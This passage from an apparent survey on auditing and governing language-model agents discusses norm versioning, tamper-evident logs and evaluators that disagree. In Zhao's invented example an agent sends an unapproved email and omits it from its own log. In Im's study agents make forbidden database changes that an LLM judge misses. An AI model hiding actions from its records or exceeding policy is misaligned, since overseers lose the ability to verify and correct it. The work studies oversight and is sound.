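|---|---|---|---|
| Rehm's fishery | Members | The program applies it | Many removal laws, few of which passed |
| *Internal vs. External*, voted | Members | It doesn't, unless agents comply | Penalties in 29 of 30 runs, but never punishment at an agent's own cost |
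| *Internal vs. External*, evolved | An outside program | An agent pays to punish another | Punishment for low contributions |
| *Law in Silico* | A separate legislature | A separate enforcer applies it | Fines on the company |

The last row refers to *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which simulates a company and three workers in an isolated town. The company tries to maximise its profit, for example by cutting wages or spending less on safety. The workers can negotiate, strike or go to court, but they can't write laws themselves. A language model acting as the legislature reviews their lawsuits and changes the law where it finds a gap. The legislature has no reason to spare the company, because it isn't a party to the dispute.

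Each arrangement ran six times for four simulated months. The workers' welfare averaged 58.8 without law and 67.5 when the legislature could make laws, although individual results varied by about 12 points in the first case and 7 in the second. At first the workers did slightly better without law, because strikes and sabotage won them concessions. The company then offered bonuses to some of them, and in seven of eight attempts this left fewer than two workers protesting. When there was a legislature, the company looked for a new loophole each time the law closed one.

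Wang and colleagues also tested a corrupt version, in which each ruling or law in the workers' favour had a 70% chance of being reversed. The workers filed about half as many lawsuits (3.7 per run instead of 7), while the company filed about five times as many (4.3 instead of 0.8). In another test, workers benefited less from the right to seek rule changes when they had to pay court fees and miss work to sue. Their average welfare was 69.6, compared with 74.7 without these costs.

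The wording of the prompts may explain the missing punishment rule better than reluctance among the voters does. In *Internal vs. External*, the instructions for the evolutionary search list every action in the public goods game, including punishment, and show with numbers why an agent gains by contributing nothing. Another prompt, used to judge candidate constitutions, includes resistance to free-riding and strategic use of punishment among its criteria. The prompt for voters' amendments covers gaps in the constitution, eliminated agents, and the balance between survival and productivity, but mentions neither free-riding nor punishment. Rehm's agents, like the search, received a list of everything they could change, in their case by law. It included an entry for whether an agent is in the game, and their proposals used that entry heavily. To test for reluctance, an experimenter would have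 to give the voters and the search the same description of the game.

### Small groups and short runs

In each of Rehm's communities, all five agents ran on the same model, which also summarised the laws for the ballot. The agents in *Internal vs. External* all ran on GPT-OSS-120B, a model from 2025. These groups are much more uniform than the membership of an open system. Only NomicLaw mixed different models, and its laws had no effect. The groups were also too small for parties to form or for members to vote on laws they hadn't read.

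Nobody joined these communities after the start. Ostrom's first principle concerns who may use a resource, but members here could decide only whom to expel, not whom to admit. A newcomer would have to learn rules that others had made, and might vote to change them. Runs of 12 rounds or 40 turns are also too short to show whether old laws pile up until they obstruct each other. In Gupta and colleagues' fishery, the most successful groups were still going when the experiment ended, so how long they would have lasted is unknown.

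The procedure for changing the rules also stayed fixed. A majority decided rule changes in Rehm's fishery and in *Internal vs. External*, and no agent could propose to change that. So these experiments can't show whether language-model agents would lower a voting threshold to pass a later proposal, as two subjects do in Artikis's example run.

In most of the experiments, the circumstances also stayed the same during a run. The voters in *Internal vs. External* coped with a multiplier of 0.75, but they started from a blank constitution and never had to abandon a rule that had once worked. Rehm's lake did shrink during the run, and most communities failed to adapt in time. *Internal vs. External* proposes using a search to find the first constitution and then letting the members amend it. A simple test in the public goods game would start agents with the rule to contribute 10 tokens, drop the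 multiplier from 1.5 to 0.75 halfway through, and count how many rounds pass before they repeal the rule.

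## Can anyone establish afterwards which rule applied and why?

When norms change, a decision can still matter after the norm it was based on is gone. For example, an author may contest a fee that the framework charged under a page limit that no longer exists. To settle the dispute, someone must reconstruct the decision from whatever the system recorded at the time.

### What the record has to contain

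Suppose the framework charges an author, Karim, for submitting a 16-page paper. An auditor needs five things to check the charge:

| What the auditor needs | In Karim's case |
|---|---|
| The facts | The file and the time it arrived |
| The version of the norm then in force | At most 15 pages |
| The classification of the event | The list of references counts as a page |
| The inference | 16 is more than 15 and submissions were open, so there was a violation and a fee |
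| The origin of the norm | Who set the limit, and what gave them the power to do so |

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a rule depends on a piece of information that no record contains, nobody can determine compliance from the records, however many events they cover. For example, if the server logs every upload but deletes the files without storing their page counts, Karim can't use the log to check whether an upload complied with a rule about page counts.

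Designers can easily forget to record the classification, because software often makes it without an explicit step. For example, a function that counts all the pages in a file counts the references too. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a separate signed record for each classification, with the event, the policy or rule of thumb applied, the reason and the time. Karim could then dispute how the pages were counted while accepting the limit.

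*DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for records of agents' decisions, distinguishes who performed an action from whose approval allowed it. A record of a norm change should therefore name both the chair and the rule that lets the chair make the change. If members voted, the record should include what they saw, since the voters in Rehm's fishery saw a summary of each law and not its code.

### One upload and two limits

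Karim's case could produce this log:

| Time of entry | Entry |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Chair sets the limit to 15 pages (version 1), applying from Monday 09:00 |
| Monday 12:00 | Karim's agent uploads a paper, and the server counts 16 pages |
| Monday 12:00 | Framework records a violation of version 1 and charges a fee |
| Monday 17:00 | Chair sets the limit to 16 pages (version 2), applying from Monday 09:00 |
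| Tuesday 10:00 | Karim asks for the fee back |

Many systems would log the upload and the fee but not the changes to the limit. If such a system also stores only the current norm, the auditor finds a limit of 16 pages on Tuesday and a fee for a 16-page paper. The fee looks like a mistake. The entry about the violation refers to version 1, but nobody can look up what that was. Storing more about the norms makes more questions answerable:

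| Question | Current norm only | Every version, without dates | Every version, with both dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the limit in version 1? | Unknown | 15 pages | 15 pages |
| Was version 1 in force when the paper arrived? | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| After the change, which limit applies to Monday noon? | Unknown | Unknown | 16 pages |

The two dates are when the chair made the change and the time from which it applies, much like the two time lines of Governatori and Rotolo. Recording only one can be worse than recording neither, because it leads to a definite wrong answer. If the system stores only that the chair made the change at 17:00, the auditor concludes that the limit for noon is still 15 pages. If it stores only that the new limit applies from 09:00, the framework seems to have charged Karim under the wrong limit, and someone may look for a software fault that doesn't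 exist. With both dates, the auditor can tell that the framework was right to charge the fee at noon and that the paper has counted as compliant since 17:00.

That still doesn't settle whether Karim gets his money back. If the change works like an annulment, he should, but if it works like a repeal, the fee probably stands. The chair may also have lacked the power to backdate it. If the conference's rules allow changes to take effect only from the time they are made, version 2 can't apply before 17:00 and Karim still owes the fee.

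Brown (2026), in *Quipu*, tested a database that stores both dates for its rules as well as its facts. In a scripted run, the database made 56 decisions on whether to accept new data, and one rule changed partway through. Afterwards, all 50 acceptances could be derived again under the rules in force at the time, but they would have looked like breaches under the amended rule. Brown designed the run so that the decisions came before the change, so it demonstrates the method but doesn't measure how often such errors occur.

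The six refusals were harder to check. The database kept its verdicts but not the rejected data, so Brown could confirm which rules had applied but could not derive the refusals again. A conference that blocks long papers and discards the files would have the same problem if an author claimed that the rejected paper had only 15 pages.

Records of legislation also need both the date when a law becomes known and the date when it applies. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a system that checks companies' agents against policies and laws, keeps the two separate. The European Union's AI Act, for example, dates from 2024 and requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), this duty applies only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. An auditor who found no logs from 2026 would therefore be wrong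 to report a breach of this duty.

### Before, during and after a run

Van Binsbergen and colleagues distinguish compliance, which relates a system's design to its requirements, from conformance, which relates a log of events to them. This gives three kinds of check:

| Check | What it compares with the norms | What it could find at the conference |
|---|---|---|
| Static compliance checking, before the fact (*ex ante*) | A model of the design | Authors can replace a short file with a long one that nobody counts |
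| Dynamic compliance checking, at runtime | Events so far | Karim's paper has 16 pages and the limit is 15 |
| Auditing, after the fact (*ex post*) | A completed log, usually for a set period | The chair's later change also covers Monday noon |

(Despite its name, dynamic compliance checking tests conformance, because it works on events.)

At noon, Karim could not have learned from either of the first two checks that his paper would count as compliant by the evening. An audit can show this, but only when it is too late to prevent anything. Old logs can also help test a new norm. *VeriWeave Govern* reruns stored cases under a draft policy and lists those the policy would newly allow, deny or send for review.

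eFLINT's reference interpreter keeps an execution history, so a user can return to an earlier state and retrace causes and effects. In the auction, an auditor could go back to the moment before David ended the bidding and see that this act created Bob's duty to pay. But neither eFLINT's reference interpreter nor its Clingo version can yet report how a fact came to be true, as a list of the rules and statements that led to it. Van Binsbergen and colleagues find this difficult partly because eFLINT reasons by default. Bob may be the highest bidder because nobody bid more, and an explanation has to account for bids that don't exist.

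A case may run for months, and the norms may change during that time. The case's history can be stored in the interpreter, which is faster, or in a separate database, which survives a crash. Either way, an auditor also needs the old definitions, because facts recorded under them may not fit a redefined type.

### What a digest proves

An auditor also has to know that nobody has altered the log. A cryptographic digest is a short fingerprint of a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different one. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a log in which each entry includes a digest of its own content and of the previous entry's digest:

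hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the digest function, and the first entry uses a fixed starting value. If someone changes "16 pages" to "15 pages" in Karim's entry, its digest no longer matches, and a program that recomputes the chain reports where the first mismatch is.

A log is append-only if people can add entries but not delete or reorder them. Whoever runs the server may still be able to rewrite the whole chain from Karim's entry onwards and recompute every digest. To rule this out, somebody else has to hold a recent digest. The conference could send one to each author as a receipt.

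Even then, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that publishing a digest can prove only that a record existed and hasn't changed, not who wrote it, whether they were authorised, or whether it is true. The digests in the Cournot study's log, for example, don't show that the firms colluded.

A digest also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Zhao proves this with two possible histories. In the first, an agent sends two emails, both with a person's approval. In the second, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both cases and every digest matches, so no reliable method can confirm from the log that a person approved every email.

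Confirming such a claim requires a record that the agent doesn't write. In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. Zhao first makes the claim precise: in March, every external email with an attachment had prior approval for that recipient and that file, as version 3 of the firm's policy required. The agent, an approval server and the mail gateway each keep a log.

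| Email | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First | All three logs agree | Complied |
| Second | The user confirmed in a chat window, but the complete approval log has no entry | Violated |
| Third | The approval log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
| Fourth | The gateway delivered it, but the agent's signed log doesn't contain it | Undecidable |

The second email alone refutes the firm's claim. The fourth remains undecidable because a person may have sent it from the same account.

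Few systems have a second record of this kind. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them, only the software that drives the agent writes the record. Human and AI readers could often name what had gone wrong in a run, but the best noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made to the records. In a test that Zhao cites, digests computed over such a log detected none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software detected all of them.

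### Whether the classification was right

Suppose the log is complete and nobody has altered it. Karim may still argue that his sixteenth page contains only an ethics statement and shouldn't count. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, separates four questions about the record of a decision:

- **Conformance:** does it have all the required parts?
- **Adequacy:** are they specific enough to use?
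- **Fidelity:** is it true?
- **Merits:** was the decision right?

A general-purpose program can check only whether a record has the required fields. Brandes made 164 faulty variants of three invented records and checked them against a formal template. The check rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted the rest. It even accepted a record whose claim, rule and way to appeal were all empty.

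Real records often don't explain how a case was classified. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must give reasons when they remove content. Brandes examined 25 published statements from 25 platforms, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements before Brandes checked the results. For Karim, the equivalent would be a notice that states the page limit and the fee but not how the server counted his pages.

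### When the evaluators disagree

An auditor with thousands of cases may want software to judge them. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested how far the result depends on the evaluator. Im used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, follows a written policy and can change a database. Two agent models handled 90 tasks under four conditions, with three repetitions, which gives 2,160 episodes. Im applied four evaluators to each:

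- **Built-in scoring** compares the final database and the agent's actions with the benchmark's answer.
- **A language-model judge** (GPT-4.1 mini) reads the transcript.
- **The same judge with the policy** also reads the policy document.
- **A rule check** compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether one took place.

In one episode, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy doesn't allow anyone to cancel, and the agent cancels it anyway. The built-in scoring fails the episode. The judge passes it because the conversation is polite and ends well. The rule check reports a change that should not have been made.

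Consistent verdicts are not evidence that a judge is accurate. When the judge read the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with built-in scoring in only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that built-in scoring failed.

To find out which evaluator was right, two people labelled 120 episodes without seeing any of the verdicts. The table gives each evaluator's agreement with them, weighted to represent all the episodes:

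| Evaluator | Task handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision on changing data | Forbidden changes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% | 11 of 11 |
| Judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 0 of 11 |
| Judge with the policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% | 0 of 11 |
| Rule check | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% | 11 of 11 |

The rule check's score in the last column is perfect by definition, because an episode counted as a forbidden change only if the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for, and the rule check flags every such change. It wrongly failed only 6 of the 67 episodes in which the agent had made the right decision about changing data. But it missed 29 of the 53 in which the decision was wrong, mostly because the agent made a required change with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The rule check also requires someone to specify in advance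 which requests call for a change.

Without the policy, a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught 5 of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that humans had labeled entirely correct.

When judging whether the agent had followed the policy, no evaluator did better than always answering yes, which would have matched the human labels 68.8% of the time. The two human labelers agreed on only 65% of episodes at first, and on 74% after they clarified the criterion. Some of the apparent evaluator error may therefore come from ambiguity in the policy.

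Im also tested three gates, checks that run before the agent changes the database. The first has a language model verify the evidence, the second asks the agent to correct a rejected change, and the third stops the episode if the change still fails. Without gates, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of episodes (19.3% for the airline and 0.8% for the shop). All three gates together had no statistically significant effect on this rate or on the rule check's overall pass rate.

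Judging from the logs, the gates may have failed because the verifying model received only the last 20 messages, each cut to 800 characters, and fewer messages if the total was too long. In one episode at the shop, the order's status began at character 950, so the model couldn't confirm it and rejected a valid change five times. Im traced only a few episodes and didn't repair the gates and test them again, so the result shows only that these gates failed. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, models from April 2025.

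### Readable rules and unreadable reasons

One objection is that a readable rule doesn't reveal an agent's reasons for acting. The log can show why the framework charged Karim, but not why his agent uploaded 16 pages. The agent may have miscounted, relied on an old note about the limit, or decided that the extra page was worth the fee.

Bandara and colleagues try to fill this gap with an append-only log of the reasoning that their agents write before acting. The timing helps, because an agent that has already recorded its reasons can't invent them after a complaint. Brandes points out that American courts judge a public agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time, and are suspicious of reasons it supplies later. But the log proves only that the agent wrote the text, not that the reasoning in it led to the action.

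For many norms, the agent's reasons don't matter. Karim owes the fee whether his agent miscounted or took a calculated risk, and an auditor can check the charge without knowing which. The Cournot experiment relied on this by treating its firms as black boxes. Reasons matter more if a norm depends on intent, such as a ban on deliberately misleading a reviewer, or if the chair wants to know whether the agent will break the norm again.

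The objection is strongest when a language model applies the norm. Suppose the conference uses one to decide whether two lines of praise count as a review. The rule and the log may both be readable, but nobody can inspect how the model classified the text. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lets an auditor reproduce a decision by applying the recorded policy clauses again, which works for fixed rules. A language model may give a different answer the second time or, like Im's judge, repeat its mistake. The conference can reduce the problem by asking the model only that one question, storing the review, the answer and the model's version, and letting a person decide appeals.
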